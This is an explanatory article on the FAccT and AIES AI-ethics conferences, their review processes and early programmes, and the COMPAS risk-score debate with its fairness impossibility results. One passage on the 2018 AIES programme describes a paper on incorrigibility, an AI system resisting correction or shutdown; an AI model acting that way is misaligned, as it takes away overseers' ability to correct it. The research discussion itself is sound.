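# The FAccT and AIES conferences and the place of race in AI ethics since 2018

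## What are FAccT and AIES, and how can a conference shape a field?

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) are the two main academic conferences on AI ethics, the study of the moral and social effects of artificial intelligence. Both first met in 2018 and have met every year since. Researchers present work there on discrimination by software, privacy, regulation and the effects of AI on jobs, among other subjects. People often say that racial bias came to dominate the field. That claim is partly about the number of papers and partly about influence, and judging either requires some knowledge of how the conferences work.

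The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computer scientists, sponsors FAccT. AIES has two societies in its name, the ACM and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and AAAI (2026) counts it among its flagship conferences. Volunteers do most of the work. General chairs run the event, programme chairs choose the papers, and new people take over these posts from year to year. FAccT's four programme chairs for 2026 came from the University of Baltimore, Google Research, the University of Western Ontario and New York University. For the AIES meeting of October 2026, *Organizing Committee* (2026) lists two general chairs from Umeå University in Sweden and programme chairs from three American universities.

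Both conferences involve people from outside computer science. FAccT invites engineers, lawyers, social scientists and humanities scholars as well as computer scientists. In its call for papers, AIES (2026) promises to choose its programme chairs each year from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy.

### How a conference selects research

Scholars in history or law usually use conferences to try out work that will later appear in a journal. Computer scientists mostly treat the conference paper as the finished publication, and it counts as one when they apply for jobs. FAccT's organisers explain to authors from other fields, in the 2026 call for papers, that computer scientists consider peer-reviewed proceedings as rigorous as journals. Much of the appeal is speed. Authors submitted papers to FAccT 2026 by 13 January and had final decisions on 15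 April, whereas a humanities journal can take a year or longer. The drawback is that fewer than eight hundred people, working to a single deadline, decide what one of the field's main outlets will publish for the next year.

Selection starts with the call for papers, in which organisers set out what research they want and what falls outside their scope. FAccT's 2026 call has six broad focus areas and about three dozen topics, one of which is "algorithmic fairness and bias". AIES lists about thirty topics, again with a single entry for fairness and bias. The word "race" appears in neither list, so if race is prominent in the programmes, it is not because the 2026 organisers asked for it by name.

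The work a call for papers excludes may matter more than the topics it lists. FAccT excludes work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns" and work that does not engage deeply with the social side of computing. AIES has no such clause, and its topics include the control and alignment of AI systems, meaning how to keep them doing what people intend. A scope rule like FAccT's works mostly by leading authors who expect rejection to submit elsewhere, an effect that acceptance rates cannot capture.

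The next stage is peer review, in which other researchers judge the papers. FAccT (2026) reports that the programme chairs that year first rejected 52 of the 985 submissions for breaking rules such as those on anonymity and length, a step known as desk rejection. They then matched the remaining 933 papers with 640 reviewers and 126 area chairs, based on reviewers' bids, their publications and the focus areas authors had selected. Each paper went to three reviewers, and reviewers and authors did not know each other's names. An area chair oversaw the reviews, weighed them and recommended a decision.

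Authors had three days to answer the reviews. The area chairs then accepted 109 papers, rejected 520 and sent 304 back for revision, an option that FAccT had not offered before. Of the papers sent back, 216 were accepted on the second attempt, bringing the total to 325, or 33% of all submissions.

Area chairs could use their own judgement as well as reviewers' scores, and some authors were puzzled when their papers were rejected despite good scores. Reviewers also come largely from the conference's own ranks, and in 2026 FAccT required authors to sign up to review. People who have done well under a field's current standards therefore have a large say in who does well next. This need not favour any particular subject, but it makes a programme slow to change direction. AIES organisers have been quite open about the influence reviewers can have. In a recruiting notice on an internet researchers'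 mailing list, *AIES 2026 invites PC members!*, they appealed to people who want to "shape the field, not just follow it".

A conference's prizes show researchers what kind of work to imitate. At the first meeting in 2018, when FAccT was still called FAT*, one of two best paper awards went to a case study of software that screens reports of child maltreatment. In FAccT's press release, programme co-chair Sorelle Friedler praised its mix of statistics and social context as "the type of work we hope FAT* continues to encourage". Today a panel picks FAccT's winners from nominations by reviewers, area chairs and programme chairs, according to the author guide that FAccT (2026) updated in August. AIES gives at least some prizes by discipline. MCML's *Best Paper Award at AIES 2026 for Benjamin Lange* (2026) reports that Lange won the award for law and policy with a paper on the duties that developers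 of AI assistants owe to users. Prizes by discipline give lawyers and philosophers a chance they might not have if there were a single prize judged mainly by computer scientists.

Organisers invite keynote speakers without review, so keynotes reflect the organisers' priorities more directly than the papers do. *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026) lists the four keynotes at AIES 2026, which dealt with threats to human rights protection, AI governance in the Nordic public sector, the limits of "responsible AI" and lessons from computer security. One of the six paper sessions was on bias and discrimination.

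Each conference publishes its papers in a volume called the proceedings, and authors can choose archival or non-archival publication. An archival paper appears in full and counts as published. A non-archival paper is reviewed and presented in the same way, but only an abstract appears in the proceedings. This option exists because many journals and law reviews refuse work that has already been published elsewhere. AIES asks authors who choose it to supply a link to the full paper and keep that link working for at least two years.

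Most FAccT authors have chosen the archival route. Those who have not probably include a disproportionate share of lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, for whom the non-archival option exists. A study that searches only the full texts in the proceedings will therefore miss part of what these groups presented.

### Names, places and size

FAccT grew out of a series of workshops on fairness in machine learning that had run for more than four years. The first full conference was held at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018, with 17 peer-reviewed papers, a selection committee of 46 and an expected audience of over 450. It joined the ACM in 2019 and took its present name right after the 2020 Barcelona meeting. The computer science bibliography dblp's page *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT)* lists the 2018 papers in a series outside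 the ACM, so a search of ACM volumes alone misses the founding year.

AIES began as a small gathering alongside AAAI's main conference and later became independent. The 2024 meeting was in San Jose, California (AAAI, 2024), followed by Madrid in 2025, the first AIES in continental Europe, and Malmö in October 2026. The AIES figures below come from *The Program Guide for the Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference* (AIES, 2025).

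| Year | FAT*/FAccT met in | AIES submissions | AIES accepted | AIES acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | New York | 162 | 61 | 38% |
| 2019 | Atlanta | 220 | 70 | 32% |
| 2020 | Barcelona | 211 | 71 | 34% |
| 2021 | Online (Toronto) | 278 | 106 | 38% |
| 2022 | Seoul | 235 | 79 | 34% |
| 2023 | Chicago | 237 | 68 | 29% |
| 2024 | Rio de Janeiro | 468 | 150 | 32% |
| 2025 | Athens | 748 | 238 | 32% |

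Two of these numbers are slightly uncertain. The 748 for 2025 excludes a handful of desk rejections, and the programme chairs who compiled the table put the 2018 total at 57 papers in their accompanying text. Page numbers allow a rough estimate of how many papers Malmö had. The fourth part of the proceedings, which AAAI (2026) published on 11 October, starts at page 2,220, and its papers average about 13 pages. That suggests roughly 200 papers or more, in the same range as Madrid.

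FAccT is the larger conference. It received 812 submissions in 2025 and 985 for Montréal in 2026, and its 325 accepted papers are about nineteen times the 17 accepted in 2018. Percentages from the early years can mislead because a single paper on race changes the share by six percentage points in a programme of 17, compared with a third of a point in a programme of 325.

### What "bias" means

Much of the research at both conferences is on algorithmic fairness, the study of how to define, measure and reduce bias. Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats or represents groups of people. There are many such differences, and a system can be free of one while showing another.

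An imaginary bank uses a model to decide on loans. It receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. Unlike any real bank, it knows who would repay, which is 60 people in group A and 40 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and get a loan | 48 | 32 |
| Would default, and get a loan | 4 | 6 |
| All loans | 52 | 38 |

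A group fairness measure is a statistic, such as an error rate, that researchers compare between groups. This bank has the same error rates for both groups. It turns away 20% of the people who would have repaid (12 of 60 in group A and 8 of 40 in group B) and lends to 10% of those who would default (4 of 40 and 6 of 60). Its approval rates differ, at 52% for group A and 38% for group B. Repayment rates among borrowers also differ, at 92% for group A and 84% for group B.

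The bank could close the approval gap by lending to 14 more people in group B, but only 8 of those still without a loan would repay. Even if the bank found all 8, the other 6 loans would go to people who default. Approval rates would then match, but the error rate, meaning the share of defaulters who get loans, would be 20% in group B (12 of 60) and 10% in group A. Because the groups repay at different rates, some measure will differ between them, and the bank cannot use arithmetic to decide which one should. A charge of bias is therefore unclear until the person making it specifies which difference they mean.

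If A and B are racial groups, membership is a protected attribute, meaning that discrimination law forbids unequal treatment based on it. Even if the bank never asked about race and its model looks only at income and savings, the gap in approvals will appear if group B has less of both. Lawyers call this disparate impact, a worse outcome for one group from a rule or system that does not mention the group. The law may still allow it if the lender has a good enough reason for the rule.

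An audit is a test of a system, often by outsiders, that compares its results across groups. What auditors report depends partly on what information they can see. Auditors of a real bank would have less information than the table above provides. They could count approvals, but nobody learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans, so the auditors would have to partly guess the error rates.

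### Publishing, causing and reflecting

A conference with this much control over selection could plausibly steer a field, but its programme alone can't show that it did. It is easiest to establish what FAccT and AIES published, since anyone can count papers once they have a rule for telling a paper about race from one that mentions race in passing. Showing that the conferences caused a change is much harder. It would require tracing a paper's influence on a statute, a court or a company's product, and some reason to think the change would not have happened anyway.

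Events outside a conference also shape its programme. AIES submissions tripled between 2023 and 2025 while the acceptance rate hardly moved, and the general chairs took the rise as a sign that the social effects of AI had become a mainstream concern. If they were right, the organisers did not create that interest. Attention to race may have reached the conferences the same way, through newspapers, court cases and street protests, in which case the papers would have come whoever ran the conferences. Publication dates help to distinguish the possibilities, because research could have helped to start a public argument only if it came out before the public took up the issue. Later research could at most have kept the argument going.

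## What was on the first programmes in 2018?

Researchers had been studying racial discrimination by software for several years before either conference met. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist who would give the first keynote at FAT*, had found that a search for her name could bring up an advert wrongly suggesting that she had an arrest record. The advert came from Instant Checkmate, which sells access to public records. When Sweeney searched for three women called Jill, the company's adverts didn't mention arrests, even though its database listed arrests under all three names.

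Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, tested whether this was a pattern. She started with 63 first names, nearly all from two earlier studies of names that American parents gave mostly to Black or mostly to white babies. In one of those studies, employers received almost identical résumés under both kinds of name, and the white names drew 50% more callbacks. Sweeney then collected 2,184 full names of real people with these first names. Where she could find a photograph, 88% of people with Black-identifying names looked Black to her and 96% of those with white-identifying names looked white. In September and October 2012 she searched for every full name on both google.com and reuters.com, a news site that carried Google adverts. She cleared the browser's cookies each time so that earlier searches would not affect the results.

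| | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Full names searched | 835 | 1,349 |
| Instant Checkmate adverts on Reuters | 488 | 638 |
| Of these, adverts with the word "arrest" | 291 (60%) | 308 (48%) |
| Instant Checkmate adverts on Google | 366 | 66 |
| Of these, adverts suggesting an arrest | 335 (92%) | 53 (80%) |

Among Reuters searches that brought up an Instant Checkmate advert, the advert suggested an arrest for 60% of Black-identifying names and 48% of white-identifying ones. Sweeney's headline figure, that Black-identifying names were 25% more likely to get such an advert, is the ratio of these two rates, which are 12 percentage points apart. On Google, the bigger difference was in whether the company's adverts appeared at all, with about 44 for every 100 Black-identifying names and 5 for every 100 white-identifying ones.

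Sweeney judged the size of the gap with a test that US regulators apply to hiring. If one group gets the good outcome at less than 80% of the other group's rate, the employer may have to answer for discrimination. Sweeney counted a neutral advert as the good outcome. On Reuters, Black-identifying names drew neutral adverts 40% of the time and white-identifying names 52%, a ratio of 77%. The result has no legal force because the rule does not cover adverts. Some names did not fit the pattern. Dustin, a white-identifying name, drew arrest adverts 81% of the time on Reuters. Imani, a Black-identifying name, drew mostly neutral ones, though the company showed only eight adverts for it.

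Sweeney could not say who or what was responsible. Lecture slides from Data Responsibly list the three explanations she considered: the advertiser was targeting Black-identifying names, Google had built the bias in, or Google's system had learned it from users' clicks. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same advert text for groups of last names, whatever the first name. Both companies denied racial profiling in statements that the AI Incident Database (2013) reproduces. If the system learned from clicks, it could have picked up the bias from users without anyone at either company intending it.

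### The workshops behind FAT*

In 2014 a White House review of big data raised the same possibility, that automated decisions could discriminate without anyone meaning them to, and called for more "technical expertise to stop discrimination". Hardt and Barocas (2014) quoted that request in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* and announced a workshop to take it up. The workshop, FAT/ML for short, met in Montréal on 12 December 2014 as part of NIPS, a large machine-learning conference. FAT* descends from this workshop, so its origins include a government's request for technical help with a problem of discrimination law.

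The workshop's announcement refers to "already disadvantaged groups" but does not name race. Speakers were more specific, judging by *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a report on mathbabe, the blog of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who sat on the closing panel. Sorelle Friedler and two colleagues used race as their example. They argued that a model that sorts résumés will reproduce past racism if it knows applicants' race, and that deleting race does not solve the problem if postcodes carry the same information. They suggested ranking people within their own group and using only that ranking. O'Neil pointed out that this was in effect affirmative action, which she favoured.

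Participants also discussed gender. Anupam Datta and Michael Tschantz had created artificial web users who differed only in sex, and found that Google showed the men many more adverts promising jobs that paid above $200,000. David Robinson and Harlan Yu described working with civil rights groups in Washington. In the discussion that followed, participants decided that they needed "cherry-picked examples" of their own to counter the ones that politicians heard in Congress. O'Neil wrote that the group was looking for stories about innocent victims because people respond to them. Some of the future founders of FAT* were thinking about persuasion as well as measurement more than three years before the conference first met.

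The workshop's members went on to run the conference. Solon Barocas became general chair of FAT* 2018, and Friedler was one of two programme chairs. FAccT's lists of chairs and committee members for that year include seven of the ten researchers whose talks or joint work O'Neil described, Friedler among them. The chairs and committee chose from roughly 70 submissions, an estimate based on the 25% acceptance rate given in FAT*'s *CFP* for the following year.

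The programme chairs of FAT* acknowledged that its first call for papers borrowed freely from those of FAT/ML and other workshops. The call listed seven topics each under fairness, accountability and transparency, including ways to express legal and ethical ideas of fairness in mathematics, ways to explain a system's output, and audits. No topic named race, gender or any other protected attribute, and none does in the 2026 call. The organisers did ask for research on discrimination in general, and left authors to decide which groups to study.

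### How AIES began

AIES had no such community behind it. Two learned societies set it up and recruited people from the fields they wanted. *New Conference*, the launch notice from the ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI), lists the motives as concern over value alignment, data bias, regulation and "workforce displacement". Value alignment means getting an AI system to act on the values of the people it serves. It matters most to those who expect machines to become more capable than people, but researchers also use the term for smaller problems, such as teaching a robot good manners.

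AIES's call for papers, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, lists twelve topics, including "Value alignment", "Human-level AI", "Controlling AI" and "Impact of AI on workforce". Fairness shares an entry with transparency. The conference had four areas, each with its own programme chair. Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova chaired AI, Gary Marchant of Arizona State University chaired law, and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price chaired philosophy. The chair for jobs was Jason Furman, an economist who had led President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers until January 2017.

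The programme opened with a public panel at Tulane University in New Orleans on the evening of 1 February. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) gives the topic as "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". The organisers' description was less futuristic than that title, since it also promised discussion of value alignment, bias in data, regulation and job losses. The four panellists were Furman; Paula Boddington, a philosopher who worked on codes of ethics for AI; Wendell Wallach, a technology ethicist; and Peter Stone, who ran a university robotics programme.

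The next morning, Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad of MIT presented the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma. It had collected 40 million decisions from 3 million people in 200 countries and territories. Rahwan and Awad reported clusters of countries with markedly different moral preferences, which they hoped could inform rules for machines. Differences between groups were central to this work, but it compared what people in different countries believed, not how a system treated them.

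The first paper session was on value alignment. Its four papers covered choosing rules by the moral values behind them, combining preferences with ethical principles, a robot that learns social norms for moving among people, and incorrigibility. The last, by Ryan Carey, comes closest to worries about losing control of AI, because an incorrigible system resists correction or shutdown by the people in charge of it. Carey examined the problem within cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a machine has to learn what a person wants by observing that person's behaviour.

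The session on bias and fairness came next and also had four papers. One was on unintended bias in software that classifies text, two were on training models to meet fairness criteria, and one was on detecting bias in models whose workings are hidden. Another seven accepted papers with fairness or bias in their titles appeared only as posters. Carol Rose, head of the American Civil Liberties Union in Massachusetts, gave an invited talk on civil rights, asking whether the law could keep pace with AI and who should decide the principles that guide it.

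The call for papers included jobs, and the topic had a prominent chair, but there was no paper session on it and no accepted paper had a title about work, wages or automation. The Harvard economist Richard Freeman gave an invited talk on fears of automation and argued for policies that spread the ownership of robots widely.

### What FAT* presented three weeks later

FAT* had far fewer papers than AIES but a larger audience, and it kept much closer to the subjects in its name, fairness, accountability and transparency. FAccT's online programme lists five paper sessions over two days, on online discrimination and privacy, explanation, computer vision and language, fair classification, and recommendation software. One paper was about feedback loops in predictive policing, the use of software to decide where to send officers. Another questioned the use of statistical risk assessment in criminal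 justice. One of the six tutorials was on detention before trial and was led by a lawyer from New York's Legal Aid Society, a human rights statistician and an entrepreneur.

In her keynote, "Saving Humanity", Sweeney argued that technology designers had become unelected policymakers, and in her abstract she asked whether humanity itself is at risk. The contrast with AIES is therefore not absolute. Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, gave the other keynote, on what makes discrimination wrong. She started from the premise that people distinguish among each other all the time, often properly, and that scholars disagree about what sets the wrongful cases apart.

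Neither best paper award went to a paper mainly about race. Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson won the technical award for a mathematical study of how much accuracy a model must lose to become fairer. The imaginary bank in the previous section would have faced this trade-off in closing its approval gap. Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues won the other award for the child-welfare case study already mentioned, which, according to FAccT's press release, examined fairness in a system deployed in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

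*Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial face-analysis software and found it less accurate for darker-skinned women. The paper had an ordinary slot on the second morning and won no award. In _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_, Benthall described a divided audience. Some people were pleased to hear that companies had improved their products in response, while others found it hard to celebrate better technology for automated surveillance.

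Benthall, a researcher at New York University, complained more broadly about what he called the "mathematization of ethics". He thought many authors were looking for technical fixes to social and economic problems. He also observed that few papers criticised large technology companies directly, and that many dealt with software used by local governments. The titles mostly support this observation. *Gender Shades* and two papers on discrimination in online advertising are the clearest exceptions among the 17. Benthall suggested that the conference add a J to its name, for justice.

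### Founders, disciplines and money

| | AIES 2018 | FAT* 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Over 300, sold out | 450, sold out |
| Accepted papers | 61 | 17 |
| Titles on fairness, bias or discrimination | 11 (18%) | 10 (59%) |
| Titles that name race | None | None |
| Reviewers knew authors' names | Yes | No |
| Best papers | Explaining game-playing and similar AI systems; talk of an "AI race" | Fairness against accuracy; child-welfare screening |
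| Sponsors and funders | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, DeepMind Ethics & Society, Future of Life Institute, IBM Research AI, PwC, Tulane University | Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook Research, H2O.ai |

The attendance figure for AIES is from *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018), a retrospective in an ACM newsletter. The percentages are based on a count of titles that contain a word for fairness, bias, discrimination, disparity or stereotyping, in AIES's *Accepted Papers* (2018) and in the proceedings edited by Friedler and Wilson (2018), *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency*. The count leaves out an AIES paper on "fair play" for robots. Four of the 61 AIES papers are missing from the proceedings listed in dblp's *AIES 2018* (2018), which explains why the organisers have given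 the number of papers as both 61 and 57.

In the titles at both conferences, the word "race" appears only in the sense of countries competing for advantage in AI, the subject of Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's prizewinning paper at AIES. A keyword search would wrongly count that paper as research on race. Titles also often leave out relevant subjects. *Gender Shades* mentions gender but not skin colour, and the title "Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" doesn't indicate whether the paper deals with race.

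The best-supported explanation for the contrast is who founded each conference. FAT* was founded by people already working on discrimination, and they accepted the kind of work they did themselves. AIES was founded by societies that wanted to bring four disciplines together, and its programme was correspondingly broad. No one served on both programme committees, which had 44 members at AIES and 46 at FAT*. Some researchers did take part in both conferences. Aaron Roth and Michael Kearns, who oversaw reviewing areas at FAT*, had a poster on fairness at AIES, and Krishna Gummadi and Fabrício Benevenuto were authors at both.

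Both conferences had lawyers, but AIES also gave philosophers their own area and two paper sessions, with papers on the moral status of machines and on deriving ethics from logic. FAT* offered philosophers a narrower set of questions. Its main philosophical paper, by Reuben Binns, applied political philosophy to fairness in machine learning.

The sponsors' interests match the contrast between the two programmes, but that doesn't show that sponsorship caused it. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gives its mission as improving civilisation's long-term prospects for survival. The Future of Life Institute, which had also funded Boddington's research, works on dangers from powerful technologies, including AI and nuclear weapons. AIES organisers reported spending sponsors' money on students, speakers, social events and lower registration fees, and only Carey's paper is plainly about keeping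 control of an AI system. FAT* described its own funding as "grants and unrestricted gifts".

Google's parent company also owned DeepMind, so businesses under the same owner supported both conferences. That makes it hard to argue that corporate money pushed the programmes in opposite directions, although it may have affected both in subtler ways. The published lists don't show how much funders gave, or whether they shaped the agenda or chose conferences whose agenda they already liked.

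The evidence on selection is also incomplete, because neither conference published what it turned down. AIES may have lacked papers on jobs because economists sent none or because reviewers rejected them. The lack of a prize for *Gender Shades* is evidence of what one committee admired in the winter of 2017–18, before anyone could know how influential the paper would be.

Work on fairness had at least one other outlet in 2018, as FAT/ML carried on as a separate workshop and held its fifth meeting in Stockholm that July. A conference's emphasis could also change quickly. The 2019 schedule on FAccT's site opens, after a keynote, with three papers on how researchers frame problems of fairness and what they leave out. Barocas co-wrote one of them and Friedler another.

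## How did one criminal risk score become the standard example of AI bias?

When FAT* first met, researchers had been arguing for almost two years about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and is now called Equivant, replied that the score predicted equally well for Black and white defendants. Both sides had correct figures, drawn from data on the same defendants.

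### The score in court

Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), the company based its scores on 137 questions, which defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records. None asked about race, but some asked whether a parent had ever gone to jail, how many of the defendant's friends took illegal drugs, and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. Brennan told ProPublica that it was hard to leave out everything that correlates with race, such as poverty and joblessness, without making the score less accurate. Friedler and her colleagues had made a similar point about postcodes at the 2014 workshop.

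COMPAS scored defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime, and labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, but judges in Wisconsin also saw them at sentencing. Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, agreed to a plea deal of a year in county jail. A Wisconsin judge rejected the deal, remarked on how bad Zilly's scores were, and imposed two years in state prison. Brennan, who designed the software, later testified that he had not meant it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence originally without COMPAS.

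Another Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that using the score at sentencing violated his right to due process. The state's supreme court ruled against him in July 2016, and the US Supreme Court declined to review the case a year later (*Study indicates racial bias skews criminality risk assessment tool*, Criminal Legal News).

### What ProPublica found

In 2014 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, warned that risk scores might be adding to racial disparities and asked the federal sentencing commission to study them. The commission did not, so ProPublica ran its own study. Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed 19 such tools with a colleague, told the reporters she found no substantial set of American studies on whether the scores were racially biased.

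According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched names and dates of birth to court records up to 1 April 2016, and found mistaken matches in just under 4% of a random sample of 400. They used the sheriff's office's labels for race. They counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a recidivist, or reoffender, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. Northpointe's guide for practitioners also used a two-year period.

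ProPublica then grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" and compared the scores with the outcomes of the 7,214 people it thought it could follow for two years. The table uses ProPublica's counts for Black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Among people with no new arrest, scored higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
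| Among people with a new arrest, scored low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Among people scored higher risk, had a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| Among people scored low risk, had a new arrest | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

ProPublica's case rests on the third and fourth rows. A false positive is a person scored as higher risk who has no new arrest, and the false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. A false negative is a person scored as low risk who does have a new arrest, and the false negative rate was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. Both kinds of error therefore worked against Black defendants as a group.

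The gap remained when medium scores were no longer counted as higher risk. With only scores of 8 to 10 counted, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones. Differences in criminal record explain part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced that ratio to 1.7. The score also used many other facts, so these adjustments can't show what caused the rest of the gap.

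*Machine Bias* opened by comparing two people. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and received a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools after serving five years for armed robbery, and received a 3. Two years later, Prater was back in prison for breaking into a warehouse and Borden had no new charges. Participants in the 2014 workshop had wanted examples like this to tell politicians. The story is easier to remember than the table, but the table is much better evidence, because any score that makes thousands of mistakes will produce some pairs like this.

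### What Northpointe replied

Northpointe based its defence on the fifth row. Among defendants COMPAS marked as higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Fairness researchers call equality on this measure predictive parity, and Northpointe argued that it was the right test. The criminal justice researchers Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp defended COMPAS with a related test called calibration. By their definition, a score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. Chouldechova checked the Broward data and agreed that COMPAS roughly passed both tests.

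Calibration is useful in practice. If a score of 7 meant a 60% chance of a new arrest for white defendants but 40% for Black defendants, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race.

ProPublica and Northpointe were dividing by different totals. ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they reoffended and checked how COMPAS had scored them, while Northpointe grouped them by score and checked how many reoffended. A defendant who will not reoffend has good reason to care about ProPublica's measure, because it gives the chance that such a person will be rated high risk anyway. A judge doesn't know who will reoffend and has only the score to go on, so Northpointe's measure is more useful in the courtroom.

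The false negative rate, which is the share of reoffenders who had been labeled lower risk, is easy to confuse with the share of people labeled lower risk who reoffended. *Machine Bias* printed the false negative rates beside the words "Labeled Lower Risk, Yet Did Re-Offend", which could describe either measure. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (2017) told defence lawyers that white defendants with low scores were far more likely to face new charges than Black defendants with similar scores. ProPublica's counts show the opposite, since 29% of white defendants with low scores reoffended, compared with 35% of Black defendants with low scores.

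### Why both could be right

Chouldechova showed that four of these quantities are tied together by a single equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people marked as higher risk who do reoffend. Predictive parity means that the PPV is the same for both groups.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score marks as low risk.
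- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the score marks as higher risk.

The equation comes from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

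In an imaginary county with 600 defendants in each of two groups, a score has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% for both groups. Half of group A and 40% of group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 300 | 240 |
| Reoffend, and the score flags them | 195 | 156 |
| Do not reoffend, but the score flags them | 130 | 104 |
| PPV | 195 of 325 (60%) | 156 of 260 (60%) |
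| False negative rate | 105 of 300 (35%) | 84 of 240 (35%) |
| False positive rate | 130 of 300 (43%) | 104 of 360 (29%) |

Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who will not reoffend are still much more likely to be flagged in group A than in group B, because a larger share of group A reoffends. The imaginary bank in the first section had the reverse problem, with equal error rates and unequal repayment.

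The Broward figures fit the equation too. For Black defendants, a base rate of 51%, a positive predictive value of 63% and a false negative rate of 28% give the 45% false positive rate that ProPublica reported. The corresponding figures for white defendants give 23%.

When base rates differ, a score with equal PPVs must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both, but the equation does not determine which rates differ or by how much. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while holding their PPV at the white figure of 59%, would require their false negative rate to rise from 28% to about 70%. The score would then miss most of the Black defendants who were later arrested again. She thought it might sometimes be better to give up equal PPVs, for example by using a different cut-off for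 each group. A court that used separate cut-offs would be judging defendants partly by race, which could break discrimination law.

Her paper also showed how the gap could affect punishment. If a court jailed everyone marked as higher risk for 12 months and nobody marked as low risk, the average sentence among people who would not have reoffended would be 12 months times the false positive rate. At ProPublica's rates, that is 5.4 months for Black defendants and 2.8 months for white defendants. Real judges do not follow such a crude rule, and some programmes use high scores to decide who gets help.

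### A more general theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result without assuming a cut-off between low and high risk. They treated each score as a probability and set out three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
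- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only when the available information is enough to predict with certainty who will reoffend, or when the same share of each group reoffends (equal base rates). For example, if 40% of each group reoffends, giving everybody a score of 0.4 meets all three conditions, although it doesn't help a judge distinguish one defendant from another.

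Algebra shows why there are no other cases. If the two balance conditions hold, reoffenders have the same average score x in every group, and everyone else has the same average score y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). Two groups with different values of p can both satisfy that equation only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction.

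Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score cannot even come close to meeting all three conditions unless prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The theorem covers any method of assigning risk, including a judge's private estimate of the odds, so returning to human judgement does not avoid the conflict between the conditions.

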